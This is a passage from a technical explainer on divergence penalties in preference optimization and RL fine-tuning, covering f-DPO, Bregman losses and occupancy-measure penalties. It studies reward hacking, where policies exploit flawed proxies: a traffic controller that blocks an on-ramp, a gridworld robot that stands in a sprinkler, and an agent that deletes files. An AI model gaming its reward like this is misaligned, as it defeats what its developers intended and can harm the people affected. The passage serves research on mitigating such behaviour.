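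Chi-squared is also less sensitive to a badly chosen β in this example. It improves on the reference at any β above 0.07, less than a sixth of its best β, whereas reverse KL needs a β above 1.11 and forward KL above 4.36. This is useful because the best β depends on the true rewards, which developers don't know. Chi-squared still fails completely if β is too low. It puts all the probability on the top-scoring answer once β falls to q times that answer's lead over the next one, where q is the top answer's probability under the reference. Here that threshold is 0.01 × 4 = 0.04. For a one-in-a-million answer with the same lead, it would be 0.000004.

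Making the bad answer rarer has very different effects under the three penalties. Suppose it started at one in a billion instead of 1%, with the other two answers in the same proportion as before. At β = 1, the optimal policy would give it a probability of about 1 in 10 million under reverse KL, about 6 in a billion under chi-squared, and still 78% under forward KL. A training run would be unlikely to reach the forward KL optimum because it would almost never sample the bad answer. Forward KL may therefore do less harm in practice than its optimum suggests.

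The ceiling that protects against a rare bad answer also limits how often the policy gives a rare good one. If the third answer were truly worth 5, the average true reward at β = 1 would be 4.01 under forward KL, 2.70 under reverse KL and only 0.89 under chi-squared. Developers who trusted the reward model could lower β, but they would also have little need for the ceiling's protection.

People want a penalty both to resist reward errors and to preserve coverage of the reference policy's outputs, and in this example no penalty is best at both. Forward KL keeps the most probability on the least-favored answers, but it is the worst of the three at resisting the error. Chi-squared resists the error best, and at its best setting it eliminates an answer that the reference gave 60% of the time. That answer was worthless here, but the policy would also have dropped it if it had been good and the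 reward model had underrated it.

### When the overrated answer is common

Chi-squared's advantage depends on the bad answer being rare. Suppose the reference policy gives 40% to the dull answer and 30% each to the good and bad answers. Their proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and their true rewards are 0, 1 and 0. The average true reward under the reference policy is 0.300. With the best β for each divergence, it rises to 0.302 under reverse KL, 0.301 under forward KL and 0.333 under chi-squared.

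Chi-squared reaches 0.333 at β = 0.9, where the policy assigns no probability to the dull answer, one third to the good answer and two thirds to the bad one. The bad answer's density ratio is only 2.2, which chi-squared penalizes only lightly. Reverse KL performs best at β near 7, where the policy has hardly moved from the reference.

A link that rises faster than chi-squared's would do somewhat better. With f′(u) = (u² − 1)/2, for instance, the average true reward can reach 0.414. But no f-divergence can raise it above 0.5 here. Because f′ increases with u, an answer with a higher proxy reward always gets at least as high a density ratio. The bad answer therefore stays at least as likely as the good one, since it started out that way under the reference. In the first example the limit was 0.975, because the good answer started out 39 times as likely as the bad one.

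## How can other divergences be built into direct preference optimization?

DPO avoids computing the normalizing constant Z because Z cancels out, and this cancellation depends on the logarithm. In 2023, Wang and colleagues obtained a similar cancellation for several other divergences and called the resulting method f-DPO.

### Removing the normalizing constant

Copying DPO's derivation doesn't work. If we write the optimal policy as π_ref times the inverse link of r/β, divided by Z, and solve for the reward, we get

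r(x, y) = β f′(u · Z(x))

Under reverse KL, log Z is a separate term in each reward, so it cancels when the rewards are subtracted, as in DPO. Under forward KL, the difference between the rewards would be (β/Z)(1/u_l − 1/u_w), where u_w and u_l are the density ratios of the preferred and rejected responses. This difference still depends on Z, which varies from prompt to prompt.

The solution is to start from the optimality condition in the previous section:

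r(y) = β f′(u) + λ − κ(y)

The threshold λ is the same for both responses and cancels, but κ(y) can differ between them. It is zero for any response that has some probability under the optimal policy, a rule called complementary slackness. Wang and colleagues prove that every response does if the reference policy gives every response some probability and f′ is invertible and undefined at zero. Putting the reward into the Bradley-Terry model then gives the f-DPO loss:

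−log σ( β f′(u_w) − β f′(u_l) )

With reverse KL, this is the DPO loss. The other two best-known cases are

Forward KL: −log σ( β/u_l − β/u_w )

Jensen-Shannon: −log σ( β log[u_w/(1 + u_w)] − β log[u_l/(1 + u_l)] )

Chi-squared fails the condition because its link, u − 1, is defined at zero, where it equals −1. In the earlier example, the reference policy gives 60%, 39% and 1% to answers with rewards 0, 1 and 5. At β = 0.2, the optimal chi-squared policy drops the dull answer (reward 0) and doubles the probability of the good one (reward 1). The good answer's reward is 1 point higher, so labelers would prefer it to the dull one 73% of the time. But β f′(2) − β f′(0) is only 0.4, which implies a preference rate of 60%. The missing 0.6 is the dull answer's κ, which the loss leaves out. Huang and colleagues fix this by adding reverse KL to chi-squared.

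Total variation, with f(u) = ½|u − 1|, fails more badly. Its link is −½ below u = 1 and ½ above, so it can't be inverted, and the gradient of the loss is zero except where a density ratio crosses 1.

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) gives a more exact condition. If f is smooth enough for f′ to have a limit at zero, the f-DPO loss is valid exactly when that limit is minus infinity. These are the links that keep every response possible. The paper also shows that f need not be convex.

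### How hard each loss pushes

Let m be the margin, β f′(u_w) − β f′(u_l), which is the difference between the two implied rewards. The gradient of the loss with respect to the log-probability of the preferred response has size

β σ(−m) · u_w f″(u_w)

and training pushes that response up. It pushes the rejected response down with the same formula, using u_l. The factor σ(−m) is DPO's usual weighting towards pairs that the model ranks incorrectly. The remaining factor, u f″(u), follows from the link function:

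| Divergence | u f″(u) | At u = 0.01 | At u = 1 | At u = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Forward KL | 1/u | 100 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 1/(1 + u) | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Chi-squared | u | 0.01 | 1 | 100 |

Ratios this extreme are common because a response's ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios. If each token of a 100-token answer becomes 5% less likely, the answer's ratio falls to 0.006.

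Under forward KL, if training has lowered both responses to a hundredth of their original probability, the gradient on each is 100 times as large as it would be under DPO. A few such pairs can dominate a batch and make training unstable. Jensen-Shannon never gives a response a larger gradient than DPO does at the same margin, so it should be at least as stable. Chi-squared gives almost no gradient on a preferred response that has become rare, so the response recovers slowly, and it gives a very large gradient on responses that have become much more likely.

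The links also determine when training stops. Raising the preferred response above its reference probability adds at most β to the margin under forward KL and 0.69β under Jensen-Shannon, so most of the margin has to come from lowering the rejected response's probability. Suppose β = 0.1, the preferred response stays at u = 1, and fitting the labels requires 90% confidence. The rejected response must then fall to about 3 ten-billionths of its reference probability under DPO and about half that under Jensen-Shannon. Under forward KL, it only has to fall to 4%, so a forward KL policy moves much less at the same β.

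### The 2023 experiments

Wang and colleagues first trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews, using the IMDB dataset and a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They compared f-DPO at β = 0.1 with PPO at four penalty strengths from 0.01 to 0.3. At equal divergence from the reference model, f-DPO achieved higher reward than PPO, although PPO trained directly on the classifier's scores. Reverse KL gave the lowest entropy (the least varied output) and forward KL the highest.

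In the PPO baseline, putting a forward KL or Jensen-Shannon penalty into the reward made training unstable, because PPO has to learn to predict the reward and these penalties vary over a much wider range than reverse KL does. Wang and colleagues improved the baseline by optimizing the penalty as a separate loss, but f-DPO still outperformed it. Part of f-DPO's lead may therefore come from the difficulty of using these penalties in PPO.

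They then trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues (HH) and sampled 25 responses to each test prompt to measure diversity. The accuracy column is presumably the share of held-out pairs that the implied reward ranks correctly. Distinct-2 is the proportion of two-word sequences that are different from one another.

| Divergence | Accuracy | Entropy | Distinct-2 |
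|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.2% | 12.25 | 0.151 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 66.8% | 12.31 | 0.159 |
| α = 0.3 | 59.8% | 12.85 | 0.199 |
| α = 0.5 | 61.7% | 12.90 | 0.206 |
| α = 0.7 | 57.4% | 12.98 | 0.202 |
| Forward KL | 54.3% | 13.01 | 0.210 |

Wang and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between alignment and diversity. But the policy trained with forward KL ranked pairs only slightly better than chance, so it may have stayed diverse because it learned little.

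GPT-4 judged the models' answers on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions. It preferred the Jensen-Shannon answers to the reverse KL answers, and rated f-DPO's answers at least as good as PPO's. The models were weak by later standards. In one published example, the winning Jensen-Shannon answer to a question about the central dogma of molecular biology repeated a sentence about ribosomes.

Wang and colleagues also proved a bound on calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence in its answers and how often they are right. Tuning can raise this error by at most 2√(2·KL), averaged over prompts, where KL is the divergence between the tuned and reference policies. Since the error can't exceed 1, the bound is uninformative once the divergence reaches 0.125 nats, which is small for a tuned policy. In their experiments, which measured calibration on choices between two responses,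 the error grew during training, but less with a larger β.

### A retest with a common β

*Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2025) repeated the HH comparison with Pythia 2.8B. All the methods started from the same fine-tuned model and used the same β, learning rate and batch size. GPT-4 compared each policy's answers with the labelers' preferred responses and with the starting model's answers.

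| Policy | Wins against preferred responses | Wins against starting model | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 33.5% | – | 3.51 |
| DPO (reverse KL) | 48.5% | 71.5% | 2.80 |
| Forward KL | 34.5% | 55.5% | 3.35 |
| α = 0.1 | 47.5% | 64.0% | 3.13 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 52.0% | 70.0% | 2.72 |
| Chi-squared (after Huang and colleagues) | 53.5% | 72.0% | 2.37 |

Forward KL kept most of the starting model's entropy, but it barely improved on that model's win rate against the preferred responses. This fits the earlier calculation, in which forward KL moves the policy much less at a given β. The experiment doesn't show how good or diverse a forward KL policy would be with a smaller β. Wang and colleagues also took their HH settings from the original DPO work.

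The smaller differences are uncertain. Every win rate is a multiple of half a percentage point, which suggests about 200 test prompts and a standard error of about 3.5 points. Chi-squared's 5-point lead over DPO could easily be noise. It did not recur when Kim and colleagues trained GPT-J to summarize Reddit posts, where chi-squared's summaries beat the preferred summaries 46.0% of the time and DPO's beat them 47.0% of the time.

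### A nonconvex alternative

DPO often lowers the probability of both responses in a pair, including the preferred one, which researchers call *likelihood displacement*. Pipano and colleagues point out that the f-DPO loss contains only labeled responses, so it can also be derived from a problem whose penalty ignores unlabeled ones. They prove that the optimal policy for that problem gives every labeled response a density ratio of at most c, the value of u that minimizes f(u), if c is at most 1 and some unlabeled response has at least as high a reward. For f(u) = u log u, c is about 0.37. They therefore recommend functions whose minimum is at u = 1 or above.

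This test doesn't separate good losses from bad ones, because adding a multiple of u − 1 to f moves its minimum without changing the loss. For example, u log u − u + 1 gives exactly the DPO loss and has its minimum at u = 1, so DPO also passes when written this way.

Pipano and colleagues' method, SquaredPO, uses f(u) = ½(log u)², whose link is (log u)/u. The loss is DPO's with β divided by each response's density ratio u, which restrains a response more strongly as that ratio falls. The link rises only until u = 2.72 and then falls, so training pushes a preferred response back down if its ratio exceeds that value. Dividing by u also caused numerical problems, and they had to cap 1/u at e^50 to prevent overflow.

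They tested SquaredPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model, using the Reddit summaries. They trained with LoRA, which updates small added matrices instead of all the weights. GPT-4 compared the tuned models' summaries with the original model's. Huang and colleagues' mixture of chi-squared and reverse KL is called χPO.

| Passes through the data | SquaredPO | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.2% | 51.8% |
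| 2 | 50.6% | 48.9% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 48.3% | 34.7% |

SquaredPO avoided DPO's collapse but gained almost nothing over the original model, since an untrained copy of that model would score 50%. It did reduce displacement. Of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first pass, 99.6% kept losing it in every later pass under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. On the general benchmark AlpacaEval 2, the three methods scored within half a point of one another after one pass.

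All three used β = 0.01, a standard choice for DPO, but they restrain the policy very differently at that value. For the model to reach 90% confidence with the preferred response at u = 1, the rejected response must fall to about 0.02 times its original probability under SquaredPO and about 10^−95 times under DPO. A larger β might have prevented much of DPO's decline.

### Keeping the target and changing the fit

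f-DPO changes the policy that training aims for. Kim and colleagues keep DPO's optimal policy and change how the loss measures the distance from it. They work with the odds that a labeler would choose the response that lost:

R_data = P(y_l preferred) / P(y_w preferred)

The model's estimate of these odds is R = (u_l/u_w)^β, and the DPO loss is log(1 + R). At DPO's optimum, R equals R_data for every pair, so any loss that is smallest when the two match has the same optimum. The method uses *Bregman divergences*, which measure the gap at R_data between a convex function h and its tangent at R. This gap is zero only when R = R_data.

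Nobody knows R_data for a given pair. But multiplying by R_data inside the average has the same effect as swapping the two responses, which turns R into 1/R. Up to a constant, the average divergence is therefore the average of

h′(R) R − h(R) − h′(1/R)

which needs only the labels and the two models' probabilities. Kim and colleagues call the method Bregman preference optimization (BPO) and prove that, with a flexible enough model, every smooth and strictly convex h leads to DPO's optimal policy. BPO therefore inherits reverse KL's weakness against rare, overrated responses, and any advantage must come from how training approaches the optimum.

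The choice of h determines how much weight each pair gets. Their preferred version, scaled Basu's power divergence (SBA), has a setting λ, unrelated to the threshold λ above. The gradients with respect to the margin have sizes

DPO: R/(1 + R)

SBA: (R^(λ+1) + R^(−λ))/4

Both pushes equal ½ at the start of training, when R = 1. With λ = ½, once the model ranks a pair correctly with 99% confidence, DPO's push has fallen to 0.01 but SBA's has risen to 2.5. If the model is equally confident but wrong, SBA's push is about 250 and DPO's is about 1. When λ is zero or more, the loss on a single pair has no minimum, so training on a fixed set of pairs can widen the margins indefinitely, and mislabeled pairs can have a very large influence. This problem doesn't arise under the optimality theorem's assumptions, which are that the true odds for each pair can be learned from the data and that either response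 could win.

In the experiments, SBA did better than DPO. On HH, it won 57.0% of comparisons with the preferred responses, against DPO's 48.5%. SBA had higher entropy than DPO there, at 3.01. On the Reddit summaries, SBA won 61.0%, against DPO's 47.0%. SBA can also replace the logistic fit inside f-DPO, which raised forward KL's win rate on HH from 34.5% to 39.5% and Jensen-Shannon's from 52.0% to 55.0%.

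The gains on Llama-3-8B-Instruct were smaller. Kim and colleagues applied BPO to SimPO, a DPO variant with no reference policy, and SimPO's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 53.7% to 55.9%. DPO scored 48.2%, so most of the combined method's lead over DPO came from SimPO.

*TokenRatio* (2026) applies ratio matching at each token instead of over whole responses, and *BSO* (2026) uses it for safety training. *Direct Density Ratio Optimization* (2025) also uses a Bregman loss and gives an error bound for the distribution it estimates.

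*Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) describes methods that estimate an f-divergence between the preferred and rejected responses, whereas f-DPO penalizes the divergence between the tuned and reference policies. Using total variation as the divergence between responses gives KTO, an existing method.

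## When should the penalty compare the states a policy visits, not just its actions?

The penalties described so far compare the probabilities of responses. In a longer task, each action also changes the situation in which the policy acts next, so small differences can accumulate. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example in which a policy monitors the blood glucose of a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes and gives insulin. The true reward measures the risk to the patient's health, but the proxy reward prioritizes the cost of insulin. A policy trained on the proxy gives only slightly less insulin at each step than the reference policy, so their action probabilities are close. But the shortfall adds up, and the patient's typical glucose levels are far outside the healthy range. A penalty on glucose levels would therefore be large, even though a penalty on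 actions would be small.

The *occupancy measure* describes where a policy spends its time. For a state s and an action a, it is

μ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) E[Σ γ^t · 1{s_t = s and a_t = a}]

The sum runs over time steps t, and the indicator 1{…} equals 1 when the policy is in state s and takes action a at that step. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight, and the factor 1 − γ makes the occupancies sum to one. A policy's average reward is the average of R(s, a) under μ_π, so two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same average reward for any reward function. Summing the occupancies over all actions in a state gives a state-only version.

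### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

Designers usually choose a proxy because it tracks their goal under the behavior they have in mind. In a traffic simulator, for example, high average speed goes with short commutes as long as people drive normally. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore call a reward function an *r-correlated proxy* if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the states and actions visited by the reference policy, which they call the base policy. The two rewards can differ by any amount on states and actions that policy never visits.

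Reward hacking then means that a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. This is stricter than overoptimization, since a policy can be past its peak in true reward and still be better than the reference. In the traffic simulator, a controlled car stops permanently on the on-ramp. Highway traffic speeds up because nobody merges, but the cars behind the stopped car never arrive.

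Learned rewards also fit the definition. If a reward model's mean squared error on the reference policy's behavior is at most ε times the true reward's variance, then r is at least 1 − ε.

### A lower bound on the true reward

Let ΔP be the policy's gain over the reference in proxy reward and ΔT its gain in true reward, each in standard deviations under the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

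ΔT ≥ (1/r) · [ΔP − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

where χ² is twice the chi-squared divergence defined earlier, because they leave out the ½, and u is now the ratio of the two occupancy measures.

The proof subtracts r times the true reward from the proxy reward, with both measured in standard deviations. The remainder has variance 1 − r² under the reference policy. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, moving to a new occupancy measure changes the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². So at most √((1 − r²) χ²) of the proxy's gain comes from the remainder, and the rest comes from the true reward.

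Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, worked out the exact worst case over all true rewards that have correlation r with the proxy:

ΔT ≥ r ΔP − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − ΔP²)

Their bound is tighter because it accounts for the part of the movement measured by χ² that went into raising the proxy. Suppose a policy raises the proxy by 0.45 standard deviations and χ² is 0.25.

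| Correlation r | Original bound on ΔT | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | +0.19 | +0.23 |
| 0.5 | +0.03 | +0.04 |
| 0.3 | −0.09 | −0.07 |

With a correlation of 0.3, the same policy might have made things worse.

Maximizing the original bound is equivalent to maximizing

J(π, proxy) − λ√χ², with λ = σ√(1 − r²)

where J is the average reward and σ is the proxy's standard deviation under the reference policy. Here λ is the weight of the penalty and has nothing to do with the threshold λ of earlier sections. A better proxy needs a smaller penalty.

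The bound holds even for rare states with extreme scores, where reverse KL can fail. Suppose the reference policy visits a state once in a million steps and the tuned policy visits it in 1% of steps. Then √χ² is about 10, and with r = 0.8 the penalty is 6 standard deviations. The gain in proxy reward exceeds the penalty only if the proxy scores that state more than 600 standard deviations above average. A score that high would account for over 36% of the proxy's variance, so the correlation could not be 0.8 unless the true reward there were also above average.

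Laidlaw and colleagues caution that the policy that maximizes their bound may be no better than the reference policy. It can't be worse, because the reference itself scores zero on the bound. In their counterexample for r = 0.5, the policy chooses between two actions two thirds of the time. The good action has a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 1, the bad action has a true reward of −1 and a proxy reward of 0, and the reference policy picks each equally often. The rest of the time there is no choice, and the true reward is 0 and the proxy reward is −1. Always choosing the good action would raise the true reward by 0.82 standard deviations, but the bound for that policy is −0.60, so maximizing the bound favors staying with the reference.

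The bound also requires that the reference policy sometimes visit every state and action the tuned policy visits. Otherwise χ² is infinite.

### Why a penalty on actions gives no such bound

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that penalizing differences in action probabilities cannot guarantee an improvement in true reward. Their result applies when the penalty is any increasing function of an average over the states visited, where the quantity averaged is almost any f-divergence between the two policies' action probabilities. For each such penalty and every r between 0 and 1, there is an environment with an r-correlated proxy in which some policy improves the penalized objective but earns less true reward than the reference policy.

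The proof uses an environment with four states and rewards of 1 or −1. For r = 0.8, the reference policy spends 90% of its time in two states that it can't leave and on which the proxy and true rewards agree. It splits the other 10% equally between a third state, which has a high true reward but a low proxy reward, and a fourth, which has a low true reward but a high proxy reward. With γ = 0.99, the reference policy has a 1% chance per step of moving from the third state to the fourth, and the new policy raises that to 2%.

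This reduces the third state's share of the time from 5% to 3.3%, which raises the proxy reward by 0.033 and lowers the true reward by the same amount. The average reverse KL between the action probabilities is only 0.00013 nats, so at β = 1 the KL penalty barely offsets the gain in proxy reward. The square root of the χ² divergence between the two policies' state occupancies is 0.105. With λ = 0.6, the value the theorem gives here, the χ² penalty is 0.063, which is larger than the gain. As γ approaches 1 and the probabilities of leaving shrink in proportion, the KL penalty goes to zero while the loss of true reward stays about the same.

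Summing the KL over all steps instead of averaging it would not help, because the reward would then be summed over the same steps. A β above about 250 would prevent the change, but the right β depends on the length of the task. In the theorem, the penalty is fixed first, and then an environment is chosen where it fails. Developers usually tune β for their task instead, so a penalty on actions might still work well in practice.

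### Estimating the ratio with a discriminator

In a large environment, nobody can compute occupancy measures exactly, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate their ratio. Their algorithm, *occupancy-regularized policy optimization* (ORPO), trains a second network, a discriminator d(s, a), to distinguish the tuned policy's state-action pairs from the reference policy's. Training minimizes the average of log(1 + exp(−d)) over the tuned policy's data plus the average of log(1 + exp(d)) over the reference policy's data. The best possible discriminator outputs log u, the logarithm of the occupancy ratio.

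Each round of training has five steps:

1. Run the tuned policy and the reference policy to collect data from both.
2. Train the discriminator on the two sets of data.
3. Estimate χ² as the average of exp(d) − 1 over the tuned policy's data.
4. Replace the proxy reward at each step with the proxy reward minus λ exp(d)/√χ².
5. Update the policy with PPO on the adjusted rewards.

For an occupancy KL penalty, the fourth step subtracts λd instead.

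The exponential makes the χ² version prone to numerical problems. Training crashed until Laidlaw and colleagues limited the size of the discriminator's contribution to the reward. Making the limit ten times larger or smaller changed the results little. They also left out the most extreme 1% of values at each end when estimating χ². Both measures weaken the penalty on states that the reference policy almost never visits, where the theorem depends on the penalty most.

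Liu and colleagues found another gap between theory and practice. Policies trained with the original code, which updates the discriminator only a few times per round, still spent time in states and actions that the reference policy never visited. Training the discriminator for longer greatly reduced that time.

### Four experiments

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties on traffic control, glucose monitoring, a simulated pandemic and a small gridworld. In the pandemic task, the policy sets the lockdown level, and the proxy reward leaves out the political cost of some decisions. In the gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler from which all the tomatoes appear to be watered. The reference policies imitate a standard model of human driving for traffic, a standard insulin controller for glucose, and a mixture of hand-written and real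 government strategies for the pandemic. The gridworld's reference policy is trained on the true reward, with 10% random actions added.

The table shows the median true reward over five random seeds, with the best coefficient for each penalty. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
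| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| KL on states | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | 7.62 |
| Chi-squared on states | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | 9.07 |
| KL on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 7.32 |
| Chi-squared on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward, no proxy | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

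For occupancy KL in the gridworld, the paper's summary table gives 7.07 and 6.86, but its full results include the better runs shown here.

An occupancy penalty gave the best result in every task, but its advantage varied. In the glucose task, penalties on actions left the policy slightly worse than the reference, while the best occupancy penalty closed 86% of the gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward. In the traffic task, KL on actions closed 70% of that gap and the best occupancy penalty closed 84%. In the pandemic task, KL on actions closed less than 1% and the best occupancy penalty closed 21%.

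When the penalty compared states alone, KL beat chi-squared for traffic (−1.34 against −2.18) and for the pandemic (−10.24 against −10.68). The traffic result is fragile because the standard deviation across seeds was 22.6, which means at least one run collapsed. When the penalty compared states and actions together, chi-squared did better on all four tasks, mostly by small margins. For glucose, moving the KL penalty from actions to states and actions gained 24.5 thousand points, and then replacing KL with chi-squared gained only another 1.3 thousand. In the gridworld, the choice of divergence mattered more than what the penalty compared.

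The gridworld scores call for some caution because training with chi-squared occupancy penalties scored higher than training on the true reward. This is probably because the reference policy had already learned from the true reward, and the penalty passed some of that learning on to the new policy.

### How would a developer choose the strength?

Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best coefficients using the true reward, which developers can't do in practice, as Liu and colleagues point out. The theorem gives a formula for λ, but using it requires knowing r. For the chi-squared penalty on states and actions, the best λ was 0.2σ in three of the tasks and 0.02σ in the pandemic task. The formula gives 0.2σ only when r is about 0.98.

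A poorly chosen λ can make the policy much worse. For traffic, halving the best λ left the median at −1.35 but raised the standard deviation to about 30. Halving it again lowered the median to −54. Too large a λ can also hurt, although in theory it should be safe because it only holds the policy closer to the reference. For glucose, setting λ to σ gave a true reward of −113.3, well below the reference policy's −72.6. The exact optimum could not have been worse than the reference, so the drop probably came from errors in the discriminator or PPO.

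Liu and colleagues instead train against their exact worst case and choose the r that gives the best worst-case reward, which they can estimate without the true reward. Their policies had better worst-case rewards than ORPO's, as expected from a method that maximizes worst-case reward, and remained competitive on the true reward.

In some tasks no value of λ may work. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested this in four gridworlds, each with three policies: a safe reference, a policy that exploits the flawed reward, and a policy trained on the true reward. They asked whether any λ would give the third policy a better penalized score than both of the others. If the exploiting policy is further from the reference than the good one, λ must satisfy

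(P_hack − P_good)/(D_hack − D_good) < λ < (P_good − P_ref)/D_good

where P is a policy's proxy reward and D its occupancy divergence from the reference. λ has to be large enough to rule out the exploit but small enough to allow the improvement. When the good policy is itself far from the reference, these two requirements can conflict.

They repeated the test with ten seeds. When the policies sampled actions with probability proportional to the exponential of their estimated value, a suitable λ existed for every seed in one gridworld and for none in the other three, whether D was √χ² or KL. When the policies took the action with the highest estimated value except for 5% random moves, a suitable λ existed for 60%, 40%, 30% and 0% of seeds with √χ², and for 40%, 50%, 0% and 0% with KL. One of the failures was a tomato-watering task like the one where ORPO had done well, but here the reference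 policy had learned in a version without the exploit and had never received the true reward where the two differ.

The test compares three finished policies and involves no training with the penalty, so an intermediate policy could still score best and improve on the reference. Opryshko and colleagues propose a different safeguard that checks each new experience before the agent learns from it and rejects any that would lead to a policy the agent currently rates lower. It performed nearly as well as training on the true reward in all four gridworlds, but it needs initial data free of reward hacking.

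### From single answers to agents

For a chatbot that answers once, comparing occupancies is the same as comparing responses. The prompt is the state and the whole response is the action. Both policies face the same prompts, so a prompt's probability cancels from the occupancy ratio, leaving only the ratio of the response's probabilities under the two policies. The two comparisons therefore agree for every f-divergence, which is why Laidlaw and colleagues used only response penalties in their language-model experiment. For reverse KL, they prove that the equality also holds when each token counts as an action and the text so far is the state, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text and the logarithms of the token ratios add up to the logarithm of the response ratio.

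They expect the two kinds of penalty to differ for agents that use tools over many turns, but this depends on what counts as the state. If the state is the full transcript, including every reply from a tool, both policies have the same chance of receiving a given reply after the same history. Those chances cancel, so the KL summed over the agent's actions equals the KL between transcripts. The penalties differ when the state is something outside the transcript, such as the files on a computer.

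*Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) gives the exact relation for a single step. If one groups outputs by the state they lead to, then

KL over outputs = KL over next states + average KL among outputs that lead to the same state

The KL over outputs is therefore never smaller than the KL over states. An ordinary KL penalty limits changes in the states an agent reaches, but it also penalizes harmless changes in wording. Suppose an agent rephrases its commands for 50 turns without affecting any file, and each rephrasing adds 0.2 nats to the KL, for a total of 10 nats. Learning to delete an important file in 1% of episodes, when the reference would do so in one in a million, adds only 0.08 nats. A chi-squared penalty on the final state of the files would be zero for the rephrasing and about 100 for the deletion.

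Recent work on language agents has mostly compared actions. *Fathom-DeepResearch* (2025) trains a model to search for information over many turns with an ordinary KL penalty towards a reference policy, and *SkillShift-Bench* (2026) analyzes web agents with an objective that subtracts the log ratio of action probabilities at each step. *GUI-Libra* (2026) reports that many projects that train on automatically checked answers drop the KL penalty for efficiency. It argues for keeping the penalty when training agents to operate graphical interfaces, because the training signal is only partly reliable. A click that matches a human demonstration is probably right, but one that doesn't may also be right.

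*GUI-Libra* also proves that limiting the KL in every state limits how far the distribution of visited states can drift, though the limit loosens as the task gets longer. At 0.01 nats per step, the total can reach 0.5 nats after 50 steps. By Pinsker's inequality, the two policies' chances of being in a given set of states could then differ by up to 50 percentage points. *Critical-State RL* (2026) evaluates an update to a single tool call as if the agent's other calls stayed the same. Because the update can change those calls too, the paper uses the same inequality to bound the resulting error.

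A KL penalty on actions can also prevent changes that developers want. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) gave computer-use agents a bonus for making successful tool calls. A penalty for diverging from the original model cancelled the bonus, because at each step it pulled the agent back more strongly than the bonus moved it away. The paper instead penalized divergence from the policy that had generated the current batch of attempts. That reference changes as the agent trains, so the penalty limits the size of each update but not the total distance from the original model. The occupancy bound therefore no longer protects against gradual movement towards reward hacking.

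## Can a model be aligned by matching a target distribution?

A divergence can also serve as the loss itself, so that training tries to reduce the policy's divergence from a target distribution p, which describes the responses developers want. When used as a penalty, a divergence accompanies a reward and measures how far the policy has moved from the reference.

The choice of divergence determines the optimal policy when it is used as a penalty, but usually not when it is used as a loss, because the divergences discussed here all reach zero only when the policy equals the target. In the earlier case of a dull, a good and an overrated bad answer, a reverse KL penalty at β = 1 led to probabilities of 19%, 34% and 47%, while a forward KL penalty put 78% on the bad answer. But if developers make the first set of probabilities their target, then forward KL, Jensen-Shannon and chi-squared losses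 all lead to it. Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023) explain in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* that the choice of loss still matters when the model cannot represent the target or when one loss is easier to minimize than another.

### Tuning as Bayesian updating

The usual objective already fits the policy to a target distribution. As shown earlier, maximizing reward under a reverse KL penalty is the same as minimizing the reverse KL from the policy to π_opt, the reference policy π_ref tilted by exp(r/β). This divergence is different from the penalty, which compares the policy with π_ref.

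*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets this as Bayesian updating. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and π_opt is the posterior. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes the reward as specifying the log likelihood. Halving β squares exp(r/β), which is equivalent to updating on the evidence twice. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same equivalence for an agent's whole sequence of states.

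If tuning is viewed as matching a target distribution, it can fail in two ways. The target may not reflect what people want, or the policy may fit the target badly. Korbak and colleagues also argue that RLHF works because it fits a distribution, not because it maximizes reward. Maximizing reward alone makes the outputs collapse, while methods that fit a target without reinforcement learning do well.

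They concede that their account gives little help in choosing settings such as β. It also doesn't explain why, in an experiment by Bai and colleagues, reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The limit derived earlier for normal distributions suggests a partial explanation. If rewards are normally distributed under the reference with standard deviation σ, no policy can gain more than σ√(2·KL), and tilted policies gain exactly that much. A training run whose intermediate policies stayed close to tilted distributions would therefore show roughly the square-root relationship that Bai and colleagues saw.

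### Fitting a filter with forward KL

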